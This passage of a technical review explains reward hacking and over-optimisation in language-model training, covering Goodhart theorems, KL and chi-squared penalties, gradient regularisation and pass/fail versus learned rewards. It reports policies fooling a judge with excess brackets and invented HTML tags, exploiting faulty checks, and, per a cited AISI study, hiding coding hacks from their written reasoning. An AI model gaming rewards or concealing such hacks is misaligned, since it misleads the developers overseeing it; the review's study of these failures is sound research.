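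This assignment is plausible, but the experiments did not measure the mechanisms separately. It also suits best-of-n better than reinforcement learning, because the share of the proxy gain attributed to error depends on the unit of KL divergence only in the reinforcement learning formula. There, measuring KL divergence in bits instead of nats moves part of the b term into a. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the share would be 40% in nats but 36% in bits for the same policy.

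### Proxies that leave something out

True reward can also fall without noise if the proxy omits something that matters. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several attributes that a person cares about. The person's utility increases with each attribute, but limited resources prevent them from all being high at once. An agent optimises a proxy that increases with some attributes and does not depend on the others.

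Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only advertising revenue and engagement quality.

For example, suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and none can fall below 0. As the agent shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises from 16 to its maximum of 20, where all four attributes equal 5. The proxy can still rise, so the agent continues until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 and the other two reach 0. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

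Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. They also give two conditions under which the person ends up arbitrarily badly off, whatever optimisation method the agent uses. The first is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The second is that, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that much utility is closed and bounded. Loosely, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns to every attribute guarantee the second condition, given some technical assumptions.

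The result shows that leaving something out of a language model's reward can by itself make true reward rise and then fall. It does not imply that every omission does harm, because the theorem assumes that attributes compete for resources, whereas a response can become both clearer and more accurate. The theorem also describes the limit of unrestricted optimisation, and a developer can stop well before that.

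A preference reward model probably gives most attributes some weight, even if the weights are wrong, so it doesn't fit the theorem's assumption that the proxy omits some attributes entirely very well. A check on the final answer fits better, because it gives no weight to the reasoning, the tone or anything else in the response. But the theorem also requires the proxy's score to keep rising as the attributes it covers increase. A pass/fail check gives no further reward for an answer that already passes, so the pressure to sacrifice other qualities ends once the policy passes reliably.

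Either of two changes to the model prevents the harm. If the agent must keep the omitted attributes constant, a suitably chosen proxy rises by exactly as much as utility. Alternatively, the person can keep revising the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most, as long as the agent moves slowly and does not waste resources.

### How restrictive it is to be unhackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a proxy can be simpler than the true reward and still safe to optimise. Under its strict definition, a proxy and a true reward are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. If no two policies allow this, the rewards are unhackable.

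A cleaning robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot cleans each room either completely or not at all. Any change that raises this proxy gains at least one point from the attic and bedroom and loses at most one from the kitchen, so the true reward never falls.

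That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and never cleans the kitchen, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy has the higher proxy reward, 0.6 against 0.5, but the lower true reward, 0.6 against 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their setting has finitely many states and actions, and the reward depends only on the current state and action. If the available policies include every small variation on some policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either reward is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two non-trivial rewards rank policies differently, some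 small change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not avoid the problem.

Useful unhackable proxies exist for finite sets of policies. The original theorem required only two policies that behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects it to require that the policies, plotted as points whose coordinates are their action frequencies, do not all lie on one line. If they do, any two non-trivial rewards rank them in either the same order or opposite orders.

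The theorem applies to any proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward, so it gives no reason to prefer a program to a learned reward for a language model. It also does not quite cover a real network, because a network has far fewer weights than there are possible texts. It can therefore represent only a small fraction of all possible policies and cannot vary its policy slightly in every direction. Skalse and colleagues did not fully settle what happens for such restricted sets. Still, a proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward, and a network can represent so many policies that it would be surprising if no such pair existed.

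The theorem also does not determine whether training will find a bad pair. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and note that many qualifying pairs are harmless. For example, a dishwashing robot might solve climate change and earn little proxy reward for it, but it is very unlikely to discover how to do so while learning to wash dishes.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a looser definition for proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. If a run's true reward peaks and then falls but stays above the reference policy's, the proxy is hackable in the strict sense, but the run doesn't show whether it is hackable in the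 looser sense unless the policy has fully optimised the proxy.

### Where the proxy and the true reward part

Skalse and colleagues show that a policy can change in directions that raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain why optimisation would turn in such a direction. They again describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. A reward is a fixed direction in this space, and a policy's expected reward depends on how far it lies in that direction.

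If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving straight in the proxy's direction raises both. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the shape and can go no further in that direction. To keep raising the proxy, it must then move along the face, which may lower the true reward.

Suppose a policy writes answers of up to six lines, where a substantive sentence takes two lines and a filler sentence takes one. The true reward counts substantive sentences, and the proxy counts all sentences. Starting from an empty answer, steepest ascent on the proxy adds both kinds at the same rate until the six lines are full, with two of each, so the proxy is 4 and the true reward is 2. After that, the policy can increase the proxy only by replacing substantive sentences with two fillers each. It ends with six fillers, a proxy reward of 6 and a true reward of 0.

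A small change in the proxy can change where the policy ends up. If a substantive sentence earned 1.9 points and a filler sentence 1 point, six fillers would still beat three substantive sentences, by 6 points to 5.7. If a substantive sentence earned 2.1 points, the three would win with 6.3 points, and the policy would end at the best possible answer. Karwowski and colleagues describe the policy as snapping to a different endpoint once the angle between the rewards passes a critical threshold.

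"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" measured how often true reward falls in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states. Each proxy was a mixture of the true reward and an unrelated one, in varying proportions, and was optimised with increasing pressure. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Nearly all the proxies must have been hackable in the strict sense, since they ranked policies differently from the true reward, so hackability was much more common than an actual decline.

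Text generation fits this framework if the state is the text so far and each action adds a token. For a given prompt, full optimisation leads to the response with the highest proxy score. Early training can raise both the proxy and true rewards by removing responses that score badly on both. Once those are rare, further gains in proxy score must come from choosing among responses that already score well, and the proxy's errors may determine which of these scores highest.

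A real training run only approximates this picture. All responses depend on the same weights, so an update aimed at one response also changes others, and the policy does not follow the steepest path. The policy also never reduces a response's probability exactly to zero, so its path would curve near a face instead of turning sharply. The 19.3% figure depends on how the researchers generated their environments and rewards, and is not an estimate of how often language-model training goes wrong.

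## What a KL penalty limits and what it does not

Developers often use a KL penalty to keep the policy near the reference policy, where the reward model is most reliable. Instead of the expected proxy reward alone, they maximise

J(p) = E_p[r(y)] − β KL(p ‖ q),

where p is the policy, q is the reference policy and r(y) is the proxy reward for response y. The coefficient β is the amount of proxy reward the policy must gain to justify each extra nat of divergence.

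### The best policy under the penalty

This objective has an exact solution:

p*(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / C.

The constant C is the sum of q(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(p*(y)/q(y)) + β ln C. Substituting this for the reward in the objective gives

J(p) = β ln C − β KL(p ‖ p*).

Only the second term depends on the policy. It is zero when p equals p* and negative otherwise, so p* is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes this proof, and DPO starts from the same result, solved for the reward.

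Each extra point of proxy reward therefore multiplies a response's odds by e^(1/β). Suppose a prompt has an ordinary response with a reference probability of 0.999 and a score of 1, and an odd one with a reference probability of 0.001 and a score of 3. With β = 1, the best policy gives the odd response 0.7% of the time. Its share rises to 5% with β = 0.5 and to 75% with β = 0.25.

The odd response becomes more probable than the ordinary one when its lead in score exceeds β times the natural logarithm of how many times rarer it is under the reference model. Here it is about a thousand times rarer, so it needs a lead of about 6.9β. If it were a million times rarer, it would need only twice that lead. The penalty therefore makes it harder for a rare, overrated response to overtake an ordinary one, but this protection grows slowly with rarity.

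### The penalty as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret p* as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence. For example, if the reward is the log probability that a response is inoffensive and β is 1, then by Bayes' rule p* is exactly the reference policy's distribution conditional on the response being inoffensive. Training searches for the weights that bring the policy closest to p*.

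One argument for the KL penalty doesn't depend on flaws in the reward. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, and developers don't want a model that gives only one answer. The penalty preserves some of the reference policy's fluency and variety.

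The Bayesian view also distinguishes training that fails because the target p* is bad from training that fails because the policy does not get close to it. A KL penalty cannot correct an error in the reward, because the proxy's mistakes count as evidence in the target along with everything else.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that their account did not yet explain why, in experiments on human feedback, expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The case where the reference policy's scores are normally distributed, with standard deviation σ, suggests a reason. The best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β scores σ²/β higher on average, and its divergence from the reference policy is σ²/(2β²). The gain is therefore σ√(2 KL), which matches the upper bound that Aouad and colleagues derived for a given KL divergence.

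### Early stopping by another name?

No policy with the same divergence, or less, earns more proxy reward than p*. Whether p* also earns more true reward is an empirical question. Gao and colleagues tested this by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, with penalties of various strengths. At a given divergence from the reference policy, the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty's strength, and the same without a penalty. Adding a penalty made the gold reward settle earlier.

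The penalty therefore acted like early stopping. It also widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards, because at a given divergence it raised the proxy reward without raising the gold reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes from this result that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping a run at a chosen KL threshold.

Gao and colleagues warned that the finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. Their runs without an explicit penalty were also partly constrained, because PPO implicitly penalises divergence from a recent version of the policy, which slows the policy's drift from its initial version. They did not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

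More recent results suggest that a KL penalty is not always equivalent to early stopping. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained policies of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to follow instructions, using reward models trained on another language model's preferences. They stopped every run early based on its win rate during training. If a penalty only acted as early stopping, runs with and without one should have performed about equally well. The penalised policies did better at all three sizes, and at 3 billion parameters they won 52.8% of comparisons with reference answers, against 44.2% without a penalty. However, the researchers did not compare the policies at equal KL divergence, so this isn't a direct test of the earlier finding.

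### Rare responses with enormous scores

A KL penalty can also fail for a reason unrelated to its strength. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and shows that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

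Kwa and colleagues prove that the best policy's true reward grows without limit as the developer loosens the penalty, provided that the true reward X and the error Z are independent and light-tailed and that X has no upper limit. When X and Z are both normally distributed, the solution for p* shows why. It weights each response by exp((X + Z)/β), which is exp(X/β) times exp(Z/β). Because Z is independent of X, the second factor does not change the distribution of true reward. At any given β, the policy therefore has the same expected true reward as one trained on X alone, although its KL divergence is larger.

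With heavy-tailed scores, the constant C is infinite however large β is, so the formula no longer defines a best policy. A short construction shows what goes wrong. Let s(t) be the probability that the reference policy produces a response with a proxy score above t. Increase the combined probability of those responses to c/t, and leave all other responses in their old proportions. If the reference policy's average score is zero, the expected proxy reward rises to about c or more, because a fraction c/t of the responses now score above t. The divergence is roughly

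(c/t) × ln( (c/t) / s(t) ).

As t grows, the policy produces the overrated responses less often, which reduces the divergence. These responses also become rarer under the reference policy, which increases the divergence, but only through the logarithm. The table shows the divergence needed to raise the expected proxy reward by 5 points for three kinds of tail.

| Probability of a score above t | Cost with t = 1,000 | Cost with t = 1,000,000 |
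|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy) | 0.07 nats | 0.00014 nats |
| e^(−t) (light, at the boundary) | 5 nats | 5 nats |
| e^(−t²/2) (light, similar to a normal distribution) | 2,500 nats | 2.5 million nats |

In the first row with t = 1,000, the policy behaves like the reference policy in 99.5% of its responses, so its true reward is almost unchanged even if the other 0.5% are worthless. Proxy reward still rises sharply at a tiny KL divergence, and a larger c could make that gain arbitrarily large. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They found a similar difference between heavy and light tails when they modelled optimisation as keeping only the responses that score above a threshold, so the problem isn't specific to KL divergence.

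The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find one, because the policy will rarely sample a one-in-a-billion response. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence would grow together, in which case true reward might improve too.

A bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. If a check gives at most 1 point, a response that the policy uses 0.5% of the time can add at most 0.005 to the expected reward. Clipping a reward model's scores would have the same effect, but it would introduce a new error wherever very large rewards are genuine. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses if its developer clipped its rewards.

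### The tails of real reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and a stronger one, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the chat model's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than one that produces random tokens.

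Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes of a distribution, so the researchers also ran an adversarial search for token sequences that Starling would score too highly. The best one scored about 2.6 points above the chat model's average, but the chat model had a probability of only about e^(−1340) of producing it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and raise the average score by 0.026 points.

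These results suggest that catastrophic Goodhart was not a practical problem for these two reward models, but they do not settle the question for others. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, and any search can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of the scores rather than the tails of the errors. They expected the two to match, but the first does not strictly imply the second.

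Light tails don't guarantee a good outcome either, because the proof also requires errors to be independent of quality. In a counterexample from the same paper, true rewards follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The proxy has no error except when the true reward is between −1 and 1, where the error has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. Nearly all the extreme proxy scores therefore come from these middling responses. The paper gives the average true reward under extreme selection as 0. It actually approaches 1, but either way, optimising harder eventually stops increasing the true reward.

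Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and quality probably explains the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed. Alternatively, OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

### Making rare responses cost more

If logarithmic charges are too lenient, a developer can use a measure of divergence that rises faster. *Correlated Proxies* recommends the chi-squared divergence,

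χ²(p ‖ q) = E_p[ p(y)/q(y) − 1 ].

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio p/q, whereas chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. When the policy makes a response a thousand times more likely, the ratio is 1,000 but its logarithm is only 6.9. In the heavy-tailed construction with t = 1,000, the policy raised the probability of a class of responses from one in a billion to 0.5%. The resulting KL divergence is 0.07 nats, while the chi-squared divergence is about 25,000.

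The measure comes with a guarantee. Suppose the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of ρ, greater than zero, under the reference policy. If we measure each reward's gain in units of its own standard deviation under that policy, then

true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²) ) / ρ.

For example, with a correlation of 0.8, a policy with a proxy gain of 1.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 4 must have a true gain of at least (1.8 − 1.2)/0.8 = 0.75. A weaker correlation requires more regularisation. The bound does not guarantee that a useful policy exists, and to use it a developer must estimate the correlation from some measurement of true reward.

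The researchers tested the idea on language models, using a gold reward model. They trained five runs for each setting and reported the median gold reward at the best penalty strength. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. The KL penalty gave 16.81 and the chi-squared penalty 16.94. Most of the benefit came from using either penalty, and both penalised policies scored only slightly higher than the reference. Chi-squared's advantage over KL was smaller than the variation between KL runs, although chi-squared results varied less.

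*Correlated Proxies* also recommends penalising changes in how often a policy reaches each state, which matters more for agents that act over many steps. The usual penalty compares the actions that two policies choose in a given state, but small differences in action can lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy drove patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The state-based penalty worked much better. For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two penalties are equivalent.

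### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Both of these penalties limit where the policy can go. Ackermann and colleagues instead try to steer it towards responses that the proxy scores accurately. They assume that similar responses usually have similar true rewards, so if the proxy gives two near-identical responses very different scores, at least one score is probably wrong. A policy on a sharp peak in the proxy reward is therefore more likely to be exploiting an error than one on a broad plateau.

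Gradient regularisation favours plateaus by penalising the squared size of the policy's gradient, which is large where a small change in the weights would change the reward a lot. The method calculates the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it and calculates the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients is used to reduce the gradient's size. In one experiment, this increased the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

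The most informative experiment for comparing kinds of reward used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The correctness reward came from an answer-matching program for some policies and from a judge for others. The judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that was given the correct answer and returned a score from 1 to 5. All policies also received a format reward. The table shows the percentage of test problems each policy then answered correctly.

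| Correctness reward | Policy parameters | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Program | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the program, removing the KL penalty made no real difference to the larger policy and helped the smaller one. With the judge, removing it caused the larger policy's accuracy to fall well below its starting point. The researchers saw policies fooling the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. A KL penalty prevented the collapse, but the larger policy still finished 17 points behind the one trained with the program.

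This is good evidence that training needed a constraint more with the learned, graded reward than with the program. It does not show whether the difference arose because the reward was learned or because it was graded, since the judge differed from the program in both respects. The judge was also a weak model, and the researchers ran the experiments with the larger policy only once.

Ackermann and colleagues also report a milder problem with the program. On MATH, a harder set of problems, a policy trained without regularisation kept improving on the easiest questions after step 250, but its accuracy on the hardest fell slightly, from 15.2% to 14.3% by step 1,000. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on the hardest questions rose to 16.2%. They describe the decline as a form of reward hacking, but it doesn't fit the definition used here, because the policy earned no reward for wrong answers.

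Another of their experiments shows that the result evidently depends on the path training takes, as well as on the optimum given by the formula for p*. They periodically replaced the reference policy with the current one, so that the penalty restarted from zero. No weaker penalty matched these resets, although in theory i rounds should lead to the same optimum as a single run with the penalty β/i, because each round multiplies the policy's probabilities by another exp(r/β). With resets, a 1-billion-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts won 78.1% of comparisons, compared with 62.2% with a fixed reference. One of the four models tested did not benefit from resets.

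The theory behind gradient regularisation is weaker than the results might suggest. The proof assumes that actions vary continuously, but tokens are discrete. The method also offers no protection against a plateau where the proxy is uniformly wrong, which might arise if a reward model overrates every answer in a certain style by the same amount. Ackermann and colleagues did not encounter such a plateau, but they warn that the method could encourage reward hacking if there were one.

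### Why recipes for verifiable rewards drop the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and others, removes the KL penalty from GRPO. It argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so restricting that movement is unnecessary. It also uses a programmed check on the final answer, on the grounds that reward models are prone to hacking. There would be little need for a penalty if the reward stayed accurate however far the policy moved.

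The recipe raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, to 50%, compared with 30% for ordinary GRPO. *DAPO* reports the gains from adding its other techniques one after another but does not isolate the effect of dropping the penalty. Its result therefore shows that a run can do well without the penalty, but not that removing it helped. The GSM8K results are more direct evidence, and they show the benefit only for the smaller policy.

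Developers have since differed on whether to keep the KL penalty. *UloRL* (2025), a training recipe for very long outputs, follows *DAPO* in removing it. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo as other models trained without it, and say Kimi's developers kept it for stability. Developers of the leading proprietary models have not said publicly whether they use a KL penalty.

*DAPO* drops the KL penalty but keeps PPO's clipping, which limits each update. Many small updates can still add up to a large change. The penalty also helped preserve variety, which *DAPO* addresses by raising the upper clipping limit from the usual 0.2 to 0.28. At 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient stops, which makes it hard for unusual choices to become common. *DAPO* reports more varied samples with the higher limit. Neither clipping nor the higher limit keeps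 the policy's language close to the reference policy's, so its reasoning may become harder for people to read.

Removing the KL penalty does more serious harm when the check accepts wrong answers. Solving the problem and exploiting the faulty test then earn the same reward, so without the penalty the policy may shift from solving to exploiting without losing any reward. With the penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of every accepted response by the same factor, so the ratio of right to wrong answers among them stays the same. This helps if the reference policy rarely exploits the fault.

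But *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that no correction based only on the policy and the verifier's verdicts is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct responses. If the accepted right and wrong answers were swapped, the training record would look the same, so a correction that had suppressed the wrong answers would now suppress the right ones. A KL penalty uses no other information, so it has the same limit.

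The penalty may also make hacking harder to notice. In preliminary experiments published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in June 2026, models trained with a KL penalty still learned to hack coding tasks but more often left the hack out of their written reasoning.

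## Learned scores and programmed checks compared

The best policy under a KL penalty weights each response's reference probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the penalty's strength. This formula gives an argument for pass/fail checks. If every accepted response earns 1 and every rejected response earns 0, the policy weights all accepted responses by the same factor. A graded score can give a bad response a higher reward than any good one, and the best policy then produces that response more often as the penalty weakens.

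### The best policy for a pass/fail reward

Suppose that, on a maths problem, the reference policy answers correctly with probability 0.24, gives a wrong answer that the checking program accepts (a false positive) with probability 0.01, and gives an answer that the program rejects with probability 0.75. Correct answers therefore make up 96% of the accepted ones. This share is the same at every β, because the formula multiplies the probabilities of correct answers and false positives by the same factor. However, false positives rise from 1% to 4% of all responses, because accepted answers replace rejected ones.

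If A is the probability that the reference policy passes the check (0.25 here), the best policy's pass rate is

A e^(1/β) / (1 − A + A e^(1/β)).

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as the penalty weight β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the one obtained by sampling from the reference policy and discarding every rejected response. Of all policies that always pass, this limiting policy has the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy. That divergence is −ln A, where A is the reference policy's pass rate, and the best policy stays below it however weak the penalty becomes. The limit is 1.39 nats in the example, and 6.9 nats if the reference policy passes once in a thousand attempts.

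The formula also implies that, on a single prompt, true reward cannot rise and then fall as optimisation increases. The best policy's average true reward is a weighted average of two fixed numbers, the average for accepted responses and the average for rejected ones. More optimisation means a lower β, which puts more weight on accepted responses, so true reward moves in only one direction. It rises if accepted responses are better on average than rejected ones.

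Reward hacking can still be common. On a harder problem, the reference policy might find the correct answer once in 1,000 attempts and exploit a loophole in the check once in 100, so only 9% of accepted answers are correct. As the penalty weakens, the share of correct responses rises from 0.1% to 9%, while the share of exploits rises from 1% to 91%. This is not over-optimisation, because true reward has increased.

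True reward averaged over many prompts could also rise and then fall, because the same β has different effects on easy and hard prompts. Dymetman calculates that a 90% pass rate requires a β of about 0.45 where the reference policy passes half the time, but 0.23 where it passes a tenth of the time. As the penalty weakens, the pass rate therefore rises later on hard prompts. If a check accepts worse responses than it rejects on some hard prompts, the losses could come after most of the gains on easy prompts.

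### One overrated answer under a graded score

Suppose the program is replaced with a reward model that scores correct answers at 1.0 and almost everything else at 0. Its one serious mistake is to give 1.3 to a padded wrong answer, which the reference policy writes once in a thousand responses. The table shows the best policy under each reward, as percentages of all responses.

| β | Program: correct | Program: accepted but wrong | Reward model: correct | Reward model: padded |
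|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 24.0 | 1.0 | 24.0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 45.6 | 1.9 | 46.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 94.1 | 3.9 | 96.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 96.0 | 4.0 | 92.3 | 7.7 |
| 0.05 | 96.0 | 4.0 | 37.3 | 62.7 |

Under light optimisation the reward model is slightly better than the program, because the response it misjudges is ten times rarer than the program's false positives. But the ratio of padded to correct answers is (0.001/0.24) × e^(0.3/β), which grows without bound as β falls towards zero. At β = 0.02, almost every response is the padded one. The limit on KL divergence is also higher, at 6.9 nats instead of 1.39, because the highest-scoring response is so rare.

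The reward model fails here because an incorrect answer can outscore a correct one. A program that awards the fraction of unit tests passed also gives graded scores, but if the tests are right, a correct solution earns the maximum, so a broken solution can tie with it but never beat it. A neural network that only passes or fails each answer has the same optimum as a program that makes the same mistakes. The calculation therefore supports using a reward with a maximum that good responses reach. It favours programs over networks only because preference reward models normally have no such maximum.

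A programmed check gives every passing answer the same maximum reward, so it cannot distinguish the better of two passing answers. This matters little for a numerical answer but a great deal for an essay.

### How real training departs from the optimum

GRPO optimises a slightly different objective, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analysed this for pass/fail rewards. If the current policy passes a prompt with probability p, a pass has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a failure has one of −√(p/(1 − p)). GRPO therefore strongly reinforces a rare pass on prompts the policy usually fails, and strongly penalises a rare failure on prompts it usually passes.

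Mroueh proves that the best policy in each round of training depends on the reference policy and on whether a response passes, and on nothing else about the response. The ratio of correct answers to false positives therefore stays at its reference value in every round. The pass rate in the next round is

1 / (1 + ((1 − A)/A) × e^(−1/(βs))), where s = √(p(1 − p)).

Mroueh adds a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. In the example with A = 0.25 and β = 1, the pass rate rises to 77% after one round and settles at about 81%, compared with 48% under the ordinary objective with the same β. The standard deviation s is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles the reward relative to the penalty.

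If this process settles, it does so at a higher pass rate than the reference policy's. In an experiment on GSM8K, Mroueh trained a model with half a billion parameters, and its average success rate on test problems rose from 21% to 37.5%. The success rate quickly approached 100% on some problems, oscillated on others, and hardly changed on those that the reference policy never solved. The theory predicts all three patterns. However, it leaves out GRPO's clipping and assumes that the policy can take any form the formula requires.

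Dymetman argues that real networks often can't match the formula, because they would have to remove every rejected response while keeping the accepted ones in their original proportions, which means coordinating choices at every token. Memorising a single accepted response is much easier. When β is small, a policy with a slightly higher pass rate beats one with a slightly lower rate, no matter how much less varied it is, so training pushes the network towards a few accepted responses.

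Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens drawn from a vocabulary of three. The check accepts the nine of 27 possible sequences whose first and last tokens match. The policy chooses each token by looking only at the previous one, so it has no access to the first token when it chooses the last. With β at 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token. At 0.1, it put 97% on one of them. Another policy of the same restricted kind came almost twice as close to the reference policy's accepted responses, but it passed the check less often, so it scored lower on the objective. A more flexible policy, which could match those responses exactly, also collapsed when gradient ascent trained it under a weak penalty.

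Dymetman presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction for large models, not a guarantee. If it happens, the 96% in the earlier example no longer holds. The surviving response is the accepted one that the network can produce most reliably, which could be a false positive.

The limit on KL divergence gives little protection by itself. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* derives a bound on how often a policy can exploit a check, but the bound guarantees a low rate only if the reference policy rarely exploits the check and the divergence is small. For example, a policy within 1.39 nats of the reference could exploit a check in about a fifth of its responses even if the reference policy did so once in 10,000. The ideal optimum is safe because it treats all accepted responses equally, and a policy can stop doing so without diverging further from the reference.

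Many recipes for verifiable rewards, including *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), drop the penalty, which removes even the theoretical reason to expect a stable ratio. The formula is a reasonable guide to what a well-behaved run would do, but what such runs actually do still needs to be measured.

### Where the errors come from

The calculation took the errors as given, but programs and networks also acquire their errors differently. An answer-matching program goes wrong where its author left out something, such as the rule that 45° equals π/4. It applies the same rules to text that nobody anticipated, so if the policy writes a thousand random characters, the program compares them with the stored answer and rejects them.

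A reward model inherits mistakes from its labels, much as a program inherits them from its author. It also makes errors on responses unlike its training data, and optimisation tends to lead the policy towards such responses. This suggests that a reward model's errors, unlike a program's, should get worse as the policy is trained.

A program's error rate can change even when its rules stay the same. A policy that learns to solve harder problems will write more complicated answers, and the program may fail to recognise more of the correct ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, where they measured the error rates of several checkers. They also used the checkers as rewards, which makes their study the most useful direct comparison of learned and programmed verifiers for mathematics.

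### Accuracy on ordinary answers

Huang and colleagues collected 8,000 answers to problems from four mathematical datasets and used GPT-4o to decide whether each matched the known correct answer. GPT-4o's decisions agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. The researchers then calculated each checker's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and its recall, the share of correct answers it accepts.

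Three widely used programs had average precision above 99%, so almost every answer they accepted was correct. Their recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, was lower. The study's headline figure of 86% is the average recall for the simplest program, which mostly compares strings. The other two can interpret mathematical notation and averaged about 92% and 93%. One program rejected a correct formula for the number of ways to choose four items from n because the stored answer used different notation. On a dataset of general science questions, the programs accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

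These errors are the opposite of reward hacking. In a false negative, the checker rejects a correct answer, so the policy misses a reward it should have received. This can still hinder training. Some of the training may only teach the policy which notation the program accepts, and if the program rejects every answer to a problem, that problem gives GRPO no training signal. Recall was lower for models that write long chains of reasoning, so these errors may do more harm as policies improve.

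A language model can recognise equivalent answers even when nobody has written a rule for them. Huang and colleagues therefore built hybrid checkers, in which a program checks each answer first and a language model judges only those that the program rejects. An answer earns the reward if either accepts it. One judge was an off-the-shelf DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, and a second was the same model fine-tuned on about 20,000 examples of correct verdicts with reasoning.

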